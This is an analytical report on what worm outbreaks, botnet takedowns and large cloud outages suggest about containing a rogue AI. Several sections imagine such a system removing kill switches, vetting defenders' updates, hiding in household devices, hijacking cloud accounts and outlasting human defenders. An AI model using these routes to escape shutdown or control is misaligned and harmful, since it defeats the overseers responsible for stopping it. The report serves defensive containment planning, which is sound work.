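WannaCry infected organisations because they had not installed an update. About six weeks later, NotPetya infected others through an update to MEDoc, a tax program that companies use in Ukraine. Attackers had broken into the systems behind MEDoc and added their own code to the update, which was released on 22 June 2017. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the code stayed dormant until 27 June, then began to spread through the networks of companies that had installed the update.

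About 75% of the reported infections were in Ukraine. But foreign companies with Ukrainian offices also used MEDoc, and their internal networks helped spread NotPetya to at least 65 countries. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was destruction. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed Russia for the attack (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

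The best-documented victim is Maersk, the Danish shipping company. A server in its Ukrainian office had downloaded the update. The program spread through Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes and had encrypted the infected machines within about an hour. Adam Banks, then the company's technology chief, ordered the whole network shut down, but Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that this took six to eight hours. By then, only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

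Maersk had installed the patch that stopped WannaCry. Banks, Maersk's technology chief, explained in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) that the patch closed only one of the routes NotPetya could use. NotPetya could also use stolen login details, and an administrator with access to much of the network had happened to log on to the Ukrainian server the day before the attack. Banks guessed that NotPetya would have reached 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if Maersk had granted that level of access only when someone needed it. The hundredfold difference is only a guess, but it suggests that the number of connections mattered less than what a single account could do across them.

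NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's. In Banks's words, it "basically ran out of things to infect". Maersk's specialists needed three days to fully understand how it worked, which was far too late to affect its spread through the company, so they could only work on recovery.

That work depended on a copy of Maersk's Active Directory that had survived because of a power cut. Active Directory records which people and machines may use which parts of a network, and Maersk could not rebuild its Windows systems properly without it. The company had backups of other systems, but the index to them was on an infected server. Staff then found that an outage in Lagos had taken the Nigerian office's directory server offline for 48 hours, so NotPetya had missed it. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect it. Banks estimates that the drive saved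 as much as four weeks, and Maersk's security chief, a Mr Powell, said in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that the company had been lucky.

Connections to other companies were just as important to the recovery. Microsoft had found a way to unlock the infected computers, but only one at a time, so Maersk chose to rebuild them from scratch. It planned to distribute the new software on memory sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Maersk instead sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to their local offices, where people copied it onto sticks. About 10,000 extra staff from IBM and Deloitte helped. The clean copy came from a disconnected machine, but putting it to use would have taken much longer without other companies' working networks.

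Published recovery times vary because they refer to different stages. Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* reports that Maersk retrieved the directory within three days and rebuilt it between the fourth and ninth days. The company reopened its key applications on 3 July, six days after the attack, according to Fortune (2017). Idaho National Laboratory states that restoring all the global applications took 13 days and restoring every system took several weeks. Banks later said that the business took three months to get fully back online. Maersk kept control of its ships throughout. Banks said that 95% of containers still arrived on time because ports let them through without customs clearance for four weeks and accepted the paperwork afterwards.

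The damage estimates are harder to reconcile. Maersk's *Interim report Q2 2017* (2017) forecast a cost of $200–300 million, and its annual report put the loss at $250–300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. In 2019 Banks gave a figure of $350 million. Computer Weekly describes this as lost revenue, while Idaho National Laboratory describes it as a total that includes $30 million of recovery costs. In 2025 he said $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The usual estimate of the total for all victims is $10 billion. Since the figures for one company with audited accounts differ by more than a factor of two, the global figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

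Maersk has since installed software that automatically disconnects any device behaving suspiciously. Banks said that when a related program later infected an employee's computer in Russia, no other device on the network was affected. That is one incident, and he acknowledged that it was not identical to NotPetya. But seven minutes is too short for a person to notice the problem and get a decision from someone with authority, so probably only an automatic response could have saved much of the network in 2017.

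### Did outbreaks become harder to stop as the internet grew?

| | Stuxnet | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Found in 2010, active since at least 2009 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Machines affected | About 100,000 | More than 200,000 | About 55,000 PCs at Maersk alone; victims in at least 65 countries |
| Time to peak | Months | Hours, before the switch cut it short | Seven minutes within Maersk |
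| What stopped it | Patches, then an expiry date for new infections | Registration of a domain, then patches | It ran out of machines it could reach; victims rebuilt |
| Role of connection in spread | Contractors' equipment and links between companies that trusted each other | Open internet and large internal networks | A software update, then company networks |
| Role of connection in the cure | Traffic to command servers let Symantec count infections and warn victims | Copies had to reach the domain in order to shut down | Other companies' networks carried the clean software |

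The number of machines infected in worm outbreaks has not risen steadily. Code Red infected almost 360,000 in 2001, more than the published count for WannaCry 16 years later, when the internet was many times larger. The Morris worm infected by far the largest share of computers online. Its 6,000 machines may have been nearly 10% of the internet, while WannaCry's 200,000 were well under 0.1%.

Speed shows no clear trend either. Slammer spread across the internet in ten minutes in 2003, and NotPetya spread through one company in seven minutes in 2017, but WannaCry took hours and Stuxnet took months. These differences reflect how the programs worked and what their makers wanted. Stuxnet's makers wanted to stay hidden, so they had little reason to make it spread quickly.

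The harm from outbreaks, however, does seem to have risen. The Morris worm wasted a few days of researchers' time, while NotPetya stopped cranes and closed terminal gates at 17 ports. Part of the reason is that NotPetya's makers set out to destroy things, and GAO thought that the Morris worm could have done far more damage with only small changes. But no version of the Morris worm could have stopped a port in 1988 that did not run on networked computers. Greater dependence on networks makes an infection of the same size more harmful. It does not necessarily make the infection harder to stop, though it can, because officials are reluctant to disconnect vital services.

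Some evidence suggests that large internal networks made the WannaCry outbreak worse. The National Audit Office found that 23 of the 34 infected trusts had more staff than the median trust, and that organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected. Some told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. The cause could therefore be the size of the network, the mix of software that comes with it, or the fact that a trust with more computers is more likely to have a vulnerable one.

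A handful of famous outbreaks can't settle the question, because people remember the worms that spread widely, while those that died out after infecting a few dozen machines left little trace. If defences had improved so much that 99 worms in 100 now failed, a list of the famous ones would look much the same. The 814 viruses that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed are better evidence because most of them were obscure, but that collection ended in 2000.

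Chance also had a large effect on how far each worm spread. Symantec found that the version of Stuxnet released in March 2010 accounted for 69% of the infections it traced. An almost identical version released the next month caused far fewer, although it entered the same organisation and one or two others. Perhaps the March version started in a department with looser security, or perhaps Symantec's samples were unrepresentative. WannaCry would have infected many more computers if Hutchins had really been on holiday, but it probably would not have spread unchecked for long. Another researcher, Darien Huss, was examining the same code that day and worked out what the domain did before Hutchins had confirmed it. If near-identical programs in the same place can produce such different outcomes, we can learn very little about the effect of the network by comparing one worm from 1988 with one from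 2017.

### Why a worm is an imperfect model for a rogue AI

None of these worms could change its own plan. Stuxnet's makers could send it updates, but after Iran blocked their servers, the copies there kept following their last instructions. WannaCry kept checking a domain long after the check had begun shutting down its copies. A person had to change the program, and three days passed before researchers found the new version. A capable AI system might notice that its copies were shutting down and remove the cause itself. It could also make mistakes, but defenders could not rely on it to keep repeating them.

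Because the code is fixed, defenders can also study one copy and apply what they learn to all the others. Hutchins tested one copy of WannaCry on one machine and could then predict what that version would do across the world. Maersk's analysis was slow, taking three days, but its findings remained true. If a system changes its behaviour in response to defenders, a three-day analysis may be out of date by the time it is finished.

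An AI system would also have reason to be less conspicuous. People noticed Slammer because it flooded the internet, and NotPetya because it disabled almost every computer it reached. An AI system that relied on infected computers to run would have to keep them working. Stuxnet is the closest of these cases to that kind of inconspicuous behavior, and people took at least a year to find it.

The computing needs of a large AI model also limit the comparison. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, whereas few of the 55,000 office computers that NotPetya infected at Maersk could have run such a model. The seven-minute figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the model could copy itself. It is more relevant to how fast any intruder with a powerful account can gain access to a company's machines.

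Some of these remedies would work better than others against a system that adapts. An AI system couldn't use a flaw that Microsoft has corrected, but Maersk's experience shows that closing one route may not be enough. A kill switch like WannaCry's would probably work once at most. The server in Lagos had no power, so an AI system could not have reached it any more than NotPetya could. But Maersk could restore its network from that server only because it knew what it was dealing with and could check that the rebuilt machines were clean. If a rogue AI had stayed hidden on a few machines or a contractor's laptop, it could spread again when they were reconnected.

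## Botnet takedowns and why some botnets return

Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya mostly followed plans their makers had fixed in advance. A botnet has an operator who can watch what defenders do and change the software in response, which makes it a better analogy for a rogue AI system that adapts. But the operator is a person, and some police methods target the person rather than the software.

### How authorities take down a botnet

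Most botnet takedowns begin by cutting infected computers off from the source of their instructions. If the instructions come from command servers, police can seize the servers or have the hosting companies switch them off. If infected computers find those servers through domain names, a court can let investigators redirect the names to a server of their own. The infected computers then contact the investigators' server instead of the criminals', and investigators can use the computers' internet addresses to identify which providers and countries to warn.

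Redirection leaves the malicious software on the victim's machine, so some operations also remove it. In August 2023 the FBI gained access to the servers behind a botnet called Qakbot and used them to make infected computers download a program that uninstalled the malware. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* explains that the FBI dealt only with what Qakbot's operators had installed, leaving the owners' own files and any other malware alone.

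Police can also go after the operators and their money, as they did with 911 S5, which the FBI's director called "likely the world's largest botnet ever". According to the Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, YunHe Wang infected millions of home computers between 2014 and 2022 and sold criminals the use of their internet connections. The computers accounted for more than 19 million internet addresses, but Wang ran the service from about 150 servers, roughly half of them rented from American companies. Police arrested him in May 2024. Authorities from the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany seized over 70 servers, 23 domain names and about $30 million in assets, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions. Wang had already begun to rebuild the service under another name, and the seizures included the new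 version.

### Conficker, whose author nobody found

Defenders in 2009 had no such success against the author of Conficker, a worm that built a botnet of Windows computers. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a Rendon Group study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought it. Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. A year later, it was still on between 5 and 13 million computers.

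Computers infected with Conficker looked for new instructions at a new list of 250 domain names every day. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the names, so they could predict the list. By early February 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names were registering or blocking the names before Conficker's author could use them. They worried that China might not cooperate, but it agreed quickly.

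The author adapted just as quickly. Four days after the group announced itself on 12 February, a version appeared that could update without a domain name. Another version, due to start on 1 April, raised the daily list from 250 names to 50,000, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to win over the registries that manage those domains, and most cooperated. On 1 April it blocked the whole list. But its members had missed a few names in March, and the author had upgraded nearly a million computers to the new version.

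Upgraded computers could also pass software directly to one another, or peer-to-peer. A week after the successful block, the author used this route to install fake antivirus software on them, then stopped. Nobody knows why. The publicity may have frightened the author, or the author may have been waiting for a customer.

Members of the group thought their main success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet. They thought their main failure was in removing the worm from infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure". Many of these computers ran pirated copies of Windows, whose owners rarely installed patches, and infected memory sticks could put the worm back on a machine that someone had just cleaned. Domain names therefore had to be blocked indefinitely. The volunteers grew tired, and some national registries said they would stop blocking names for the newer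 version of the worm.

After the Srizbi botnet lost its command servers in 2008, the security company FireEye registered the domain names that the botnet's operators could have used to recover it. FireEye could afford to keep doing this for only about two weeks, and the operators then regained control.

### Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet, which appeared in 2014, spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that an international team led by German and Dutch investigators brought it down in January 2021. Authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers "from the inside", in the words of Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

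Investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that Emotet appeared to have infected in the previous ten months. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how police replaced the malware on the botnet's servers with their own file, which infected computers would download as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from the botnet's operators. In April police removed Emotet from all the infected computers at once.

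Emotet was back by November 2021. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). TrickBot had also survived a takedown. Security companies disabled 94% of its core servers in October 2020, yet Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) found that it was the world's most common malware in three months of 2021. TrickBot's operators had been among Emotet's customers, and the file police used to uninstall Emotet had not removed other malware that had come in through it. Some of the computers that brought Emotet back may therefore have originally caught TrickBot from Emotet. The revived botnet was small at first, and The Record doubted that it would soon regain its former size.

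Qakbot, which dated from 2008, returned even sooner. The 2023 operation against it involved seven countries, identified over 700,000 infected computers and seized $8.6 million. Lyons reports that Qakbot was active again three months later, although a US attorney had said the seizures would prevent it from "resurrecting".

Losing money did not stop Qakbot's alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, either. The Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges that he and his partners continued their attacks without a botnet by tricking employees into giving them access to company systems. The latest attack it describes was in January 2025, well over a year after the first seizure. The seized funds were worth more than $24 million by the time prosecutors unsealed the charges.

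### Peer-to-peer botnets

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize, because infected computers pass commands to one another. Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, worked this way. It emerged around September 2011, and researchers estimated it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers. In late May 2014, authorities in the United States and more than ten other countries began redirecting its traffic under court orders, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

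The operation was more successful at isolating infected computers than at removing the infections. A few weeks later, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* stated that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the court-approved server. But the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%. Prosecutors had charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but did not announce an arrest. Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher at a company that helped with the operation, said in eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the gang from building another botnet from scratch.

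The Sality botnet began in 2003. Authorities from the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, working with the security company CrowdStrike, disrupted it on 31 August 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to the lack of a central server and reports that police had worked on it since 2017. Officials have not named the operator.

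Reports of Sality's size differ widely. Kapko writes that it infected more than 11 million devices, but CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes that figure as the number of internet addresses linked to the botnet over its lifetime. One computer can have many addresses in 23 years, so the number of infected devices may be lower. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports over 15,000 infected machines.

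### Household devices

Removal is even harder when the infected machine is a television box that its owner never thinks of as a computer. The botnet BadBox 2.0 consists of cheap tablets, projectors and television boxes that run a version of Android without Google's security protections. Criminals installed the malware on many of them before they were sold. Researchers at Google and the company Human Security discovered the botnet in March 2025, according to *Google Sues Operators Behind BadBox 2.0 Botnet Infecting 10 Million Android Devices* (Apostol, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) traces its predecessor to late 2022.

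By March 2025 defenders had cut 500,000 devices in the BadBox botnet off from their command servers. Red Hot Cyber reports that the FBI later warned the botnet was growing again because people kept buying infected products. Google, which put the total at over 10 million devices, sued the operators and updated its Android protection to block BadBox apps, but the update could do little for devices that lack that protection. Schneier on Security's *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators* (2025) describes the lawsuit as a private company filling a gap that governments had left.

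In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany seized the infrastructure of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, reports that most of the infected devices were webcams, video recorders, routers and similar equipment. The operators used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. CyberMaterial reports that court records indicate Kimwolf later resumed operation.

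In May, Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator, Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had named him in February. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* reports that investigators tied him to the botnet through internet addresses, online accounts, payment records and messages.

### Which botnets return?

Authorities seldom publish when they first learned of a botnet, so the delays below start from each botnet's first known appearance or, for BadBox 2.0 and Kimwolf, from researchers' public reports.

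| Botnet | Size | Structure | Delay before major action | Countries taking part | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 5–13 million computers after a year | Domain names, later also peer-to-peer | Under 3 months | Registries in most of over 100 countries | No, but millions of computers stayed infected |
| Gameover Zeus | 500,000–1 million computers | Peer-to-peer | About 32 months | More than 10 | Not in the weeks after the takedown |
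| Emotet | 1.6 million computers | Several hundred servers | 6–7 years | 8 | Yes, after 10 months |
| Qakbot | Over 700,000 computers | Central servers | About 15 years | 7 | Yes, after 3 months |
| 911 S5 | 19 million internet addresses | About 150 servers | About 10 years | 4 | Police stopped an attempt |
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | Command servers and domain names | Less than a month | United States (Google's lawsuit) | It grew again within months |
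| Kimwolf and three others | Over 3 million devices | Servers and domain names | About 2 months | 3 | Kimwolf did, within about 2 months |
| Sality | Over 15,000 computers at the end | Peer-to-peer | 23 years | 4 | Too early to tell |

How long it takes to bring down a botnet depends on how much harm it does, who complains and what else the police are working on, as well as on its structure. Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, was taken down sooner than Emotet, Qakbot or 911 S5, all of which had central servers to seize. Sality, also peer-to-peer, lasted a long time, but a botnet of its size may not have been a priority.

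Conficker is better evidence that peer-to-peer structure makes a botnet harder to control, because its two update routes can be compared in the same worm, against the same defenders, in the same month. The defenders had blocked the domain names, but the worm's author still delivered an update through the peer-to-peer route. Stopping a peer-to-peer botnet is still possible, since defenders eventually isolated both Gameover Zeus and Sality.

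A botnet's structure is a poor guide to whether it will return. Emotet, TrickBot, Qakbot and Kimwolf all depended on servers that authorities or companies had seized or disabled. They returned because people who wanted to restart them were still free and could reach new victims. BadBox 2.0 and probably Kimwolf found new victims among neglected household devices, but Emotet and Qakbot spread mainly by email, and Emotet came back through another criminal group. Unpatched devices make a return easier, but Conficker did not return even though millions of computers were still unpatched. The Conficker Working Group kept blocking its domains, and its author seems to have stopped trying.

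### Do defenders usually win?

Takedowns in 2026 suggest that defenders win once they coordinate. In May, CrowdStrike and Google cut off the operators of Glassworm, a botnet that earlier reports had described as unkillable (iTnews, *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*). In June, a European-led operation hit three malware services and recovered 27 million stolen login details (Fadilpašić, 2026, *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*). In November, the US authorities removed Gootloader, malware that they linked to ransom attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). CrowdStrike, which helped defeat Sality, concluded that peer-to-peer structure is "not invincible".

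Most of these accounts, however, come from the organizations that carried out the takedowns, on the day they announced success. The Qakbot announcement was just as confident, and it was out of date in three months. A list of takedowns also leaves out every botnet that nobody has found. Even the successful operations were slow to come, and Emotet, Qakbot, 911 S5 and Sality each ran for at least six years before being disrupted.

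John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas that a takedown's success depends less on seizing infrastructure than on arresting the main people and keeping them in custody. State-linked botnets test this claim because their operators have government backing and little reason to fear arrest. The United States has disrupted several Chinese ones in recent years. In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) expects China to keep building them because they are so useful, but he still thinks disrupting them is worthwhile.

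On balance, the evidence suggests that coordinated defenders can usually take control of a botnet, though it often takes years. Whether they keep control depends heavily on what the operator does next. Arresting the operator helps most, although defenders isolated Gameover Zeus without an arrest. Financial loss seems to deter operators less, judging by Gallyamov's alleged conduct after the seizures.

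### What would work without a human operator

If a rogue AI had no human operator, police could not use arrest, extradition or the threat of prison against it. Rewards for identifying the operator, like the $250,000 that Microsoft offered for information on Conficker's author, would be useless. Investigators would also lack many of the personal traces that led them to Butler, such as a home they could search. Police could still arrest any people who rented computers to the AI or sold it stolen passwords, knowingly or not, but this would slow the AI down only if it could not find others to deal with.

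Seizing an AI system's money or freezing its accounts might not deter it, but could limit how much computing it could buy. If it rents computers, it has to pay for them, as Wang did for his servers. Losing money would matter much less to a system running on stolen computing.

Of the methods used against botnets, the technical ones would carry over best to a rogue AI, because police can seize a server or redirect a domain name whether or not a person is behind it. The legal methods are less certain. The court case against Gameover Zeus named Bogachev as a defendant, and nobody knows how smoothly a court would handle a case with no person to name. But the most important orders in that case covered the traffic of infected computers, and they took effect without Bogachev's cooperation.

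Cleaning up infected machines through the malware's own update system would be less dependable against a rogue AI. Emotet's copies accepted the police file because they downloaded whatever the server offered. A capable AI system might examine an update first, or stop using a server that began behaving differently. Cutting off its connections would not require its cooperation, but many machines remained infected with Gameover Zeus even after the botnet was almost completely isolated.

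Endurance could be the biggest difference between a rogue AI system and a human criminal. The people blocking Conficker told The Rendon Group that a truly determined author would eventually have found a gap in their lists. They also suspected the author might be reading their main mailing list, which had at least 300 members by late March 2009. An AI system could keep looking for gaps long after a human had lost interest, and defenders would have to avoid mistakes every day. They could automate much of that work, as the registries did with the blocking, but somebody would have to keep paying for it.

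Household devices would be useful to a large AI model mainly for hiding its location. Customers of 911 S5 hid their locations by using other people's home connections, and a rogue AI could do the same. But removing malware from millions of television boxes would not stop the machines running the model.

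## Cloud concentration, automated updates and the cost of disconnection

Botnets survive partly because they run on machines that nobody looks after. Cloud computers have professional operators, which ought to make containment easier. Large outages are the best evidence of how well these operators respond when a fault spreads. They are an easier test than a rogue AI would be, because a faulty file does not evade the engineers looking for it.

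### Four large outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to help customers' Windows computers recognise new kinds of attack. The software on those computers expected 20 pieces of data and the update contained 21, which made Windows crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update sent more than 8 million computers into a loop of restarts, roughly 40 times the published count for WannaCry. No break-in was needed because customers had installed CrowdStrike's software to receive such updates, and NotPetya exploited the same kind of trust in a supplier's updates.

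CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, which protected computers that came online afterwards but did not repair those that had already crashed. Staff at first had to repair them manually, and CrowdStrike did not introduce automated methods until 22 July. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, its Windows software was running on about 99% of the usual number of computers.

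The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS runs several copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of its database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one copy, which was running late, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, leaving the database service in the Northern Virginia region with no addresses. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses within another two hours.

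By then, other AWS services that relied on the database had failed too. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them, and when it tried to reconnect to them all at once, its attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before one worked. According to AWS, the outage lasted fourteen and a half hours. heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) notes that the outage also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

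Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks on them. Every few minutes it sends all its machines a new file that helps them recognise automated visitors. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of that file, which then exceeded a limit in the software and caused the software to fail. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how engineers at first suspected an attack. They worried that it came from Aisuru, one of the four botnets that authorities disrupted in March 2026. The network kept recovering and failing because good and bad versions of the file alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. Staff needed more than two hours to identify the file as the trigger.

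The most prominent outage of 2026 began on 12 November and affected Microsoft's email, Teams and dozens of other services. Slashdot's *Microsoft's Global Outage May Be Worse Than Amazon's Or Crowdstrike's, Expert Says* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggested it might be worse than the CrowdStrike and AWS outages. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handle connections to its email service. Maintenance had reduced the servers' capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto them, and North American usage was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have handled this load, but the defect made them stop responding.

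Greenbaum (2026) reports in *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* that the service then automatically redistributed the traffic, and that failures cascaded from one group of servers to the next. This is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident. Ordinary conditions combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and a feature meant to keep the service running helped spread the failure.

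| | CrowdStrike | AWS | Cloudflare | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2024 | October 2025 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
| Fault | Faulty security update | Deleted address records | Oversized file | Hidden defect under heavy load |
| Reach | Over 8 million Windows computers | One region, with some effects worldwide | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic | Reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour |
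| Time to find the cause | Under 78 minutes | 50 minutes | Just over 2 hours | Under a day, judging by Microsoft's first public explanation |
| Time to recover | About 10 days | 14.5 hours | Just under 6 hours | About 24 hours |

The figures for Microsoft come from the Associated Press's *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

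### When the tools for a response fail too

CrowdStrike could stop the faulty update from spreading quickly because it controlled the only source. If 8 million owners had each needed to notice the fault and reject the file, far more computers would probably have crashed. But a central operator cannot always undo the damage as quickly, because a repair sent over the network may not reach a computer that keeps restarting.

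Several of the outages also disabled tools that people would need in an emergency. Many AWS customers could not log in to manage their own machines for about an hour and a half, and they could not request help through AWS's support system for nearly three hours. Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings. Microsoft's list of affected services includes Defender, which companies use to detect intrusions, and Intune, which they use to manage employees' devices. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic. If a rogue AI incident had begun that day, these two leading AI developers might have had to respond without some of their usual software.

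Meanwhile, machines that AWS customers had already started kept running normally. But once the management system lost contact with a physical server, it could not start, stop or change the rented machines on that server until it reconnected. A rogue AI already running there could have continued while the usual way of stopping it was unavailable, though AWS staff could presumably still have cut the power or the network connection by hand. A cloud provider can therefore be relied on to stop a rogue AI only if it can still shut machines down when its other systems fail.

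Automatic protection sometimes disconnected the wrong machines. During the AWS outage, a program that checks the health of servers took working ones out of service because their network settings had not arrived yet. Engineers had to turn off part of this protection to bring the servers back. In February 2026, a clean-up program at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and disconnected about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses from the network. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, confirm that no attacker was involved. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that repairs took just over six hours. Some customers probably searched their own systems for the fault first because they did not realise they depended on Cloudflare.

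Automatic circuit-breakers, such as those Gruetzemacher proposes, could make similar mistakes and cut off healthy systems. AWS is now limiting how much capacity its health checks can remove. That makes a false alarm less harmful, but a similar limit on a circuit-breaker would slow the isolation of a real rogue AI. Cloudflare plans to add more global kill switches to turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once.

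The speed of updates involves a similar trade-off. CrowdStrike used to release its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but data about new threats went to everyone at once. It now releases that data in stages too. Prince explains that security companies like to move fast because attackers change their tactics quickly, so a slow update may arrive too late. Staged releases would limit the damage from a faulty or hijacked update but would also delay an urgent repair during a rogue AI incident. Companies could keep a faster route for emergencies, though an intruder who gained control of it could reach every customer before anyone noticed.

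### Cloud providers as chokepoints

A rogue AI that rents computing has to open an account, pay for it and use the provider's machines, and each step gives the provider a chance to intervene. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, and at online financial services and freelance work platforms, where an AI might obtain money or hire people. Usage records can reveal an AI that passes these checks, because running a large model takes a lot of specialised computing, which the provider bills for even if it never looks at the customer's data. The provider can then suspend the account. Cloudflare's accident in February shows how thoroughly one company can cut customers off, even unintentionally.

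The scarcity and expense of AI processors would make it harder for a rogue AI to evade containment by moving. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company that CRN quotes, points out that an ordinary website can move to another region when its own fails, but AI services cannot move as quickly because they need these processors.

A rogue AI system might be able to move to another data centre if one is shut down. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers moved their work to other data centres. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes that applications designed to run in several regions can continue through the loss of one. An AI system with copies in several regions could also keep running, so suspending its accounts everywhere would probably work better than shutting down a single building.

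Identity checks confirm who opened an account, but not who is using it now. If an AI system took over the account of a hospital or a software company, the provider's records would still show a legitimate customer. A sudden jump in usage might reveal the takeover, but the provider might want to be sure before suspending the account, because that would also interrupt the customer's work.

A customer rejected by one of the three largest cloud companies can also try a smaller one, and a provider abroad may have no legal duty to act on an American or European request. This problem could grow. Some lawmakers outside the United States responded to the Microsoft outage by criticising their countries' reliance on American technology, the Associated Press reports. If more countries build their own clouds, a single outage will affect fewer countries, but no single company will be able to stop a rogue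 AI in as many places.

Cloud providers have no control over hardware that other people own. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple, technically, to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres. Shutting down one that has spread to personal computers or a botnet would be much harder and might not be feasible, and finding all the copies could be "effectively impossible". They judge that authorities could already track shipments of AI processors and inspect data centres, but that there are no working prototypes of processors that can report their own location. Control over cloud services is therefore most useful against a system that needs a lot of computing power and has to rent it, and would do little against a model small enough to run on a privately owned machine.

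### Agents that work across organisations

The outages involved automation that follows fixed rules. Companies are now also using AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and increasingly deal with other companies' agents. There is little evidence so far that agents cause large outages. Outage Roundup (2026) mentions reports that an AI agent caused an AWS outage in December 2025, but Amazon denied this. Microsoft said agents had nothing to do with its November 2026 outage. The change in who has the authority to stop these agents matters more for containment.

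In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) group deployments by how much common control exists. An insurer that uses several agents to process claims governs all of them and can stop them all. In a marketplace where many companies' agents trade under shared rules, each company can withdraw only its own agents. On the open internet, there is no central authority. Reid and colleagues warn of failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

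A retailer's purchasing agent and its suppliers' agents could react to one another's orders until every company is buying far too much. The retailer can switch off its agent, but the suppliers' agents may go on trading with one another and with other retailers. Each company might see nothing wrong, because its own agent is following instructions. To stop the overbuying, someone would have to notice the pattern across companies and either persuade every owner to act or have the power to overrule them.

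Reid and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about such failures but do not measure how common they are. Agents have only begun to work across organisations, so the problem may be smaller than it looks, or companies may agree on shared rules for stopping the agents.

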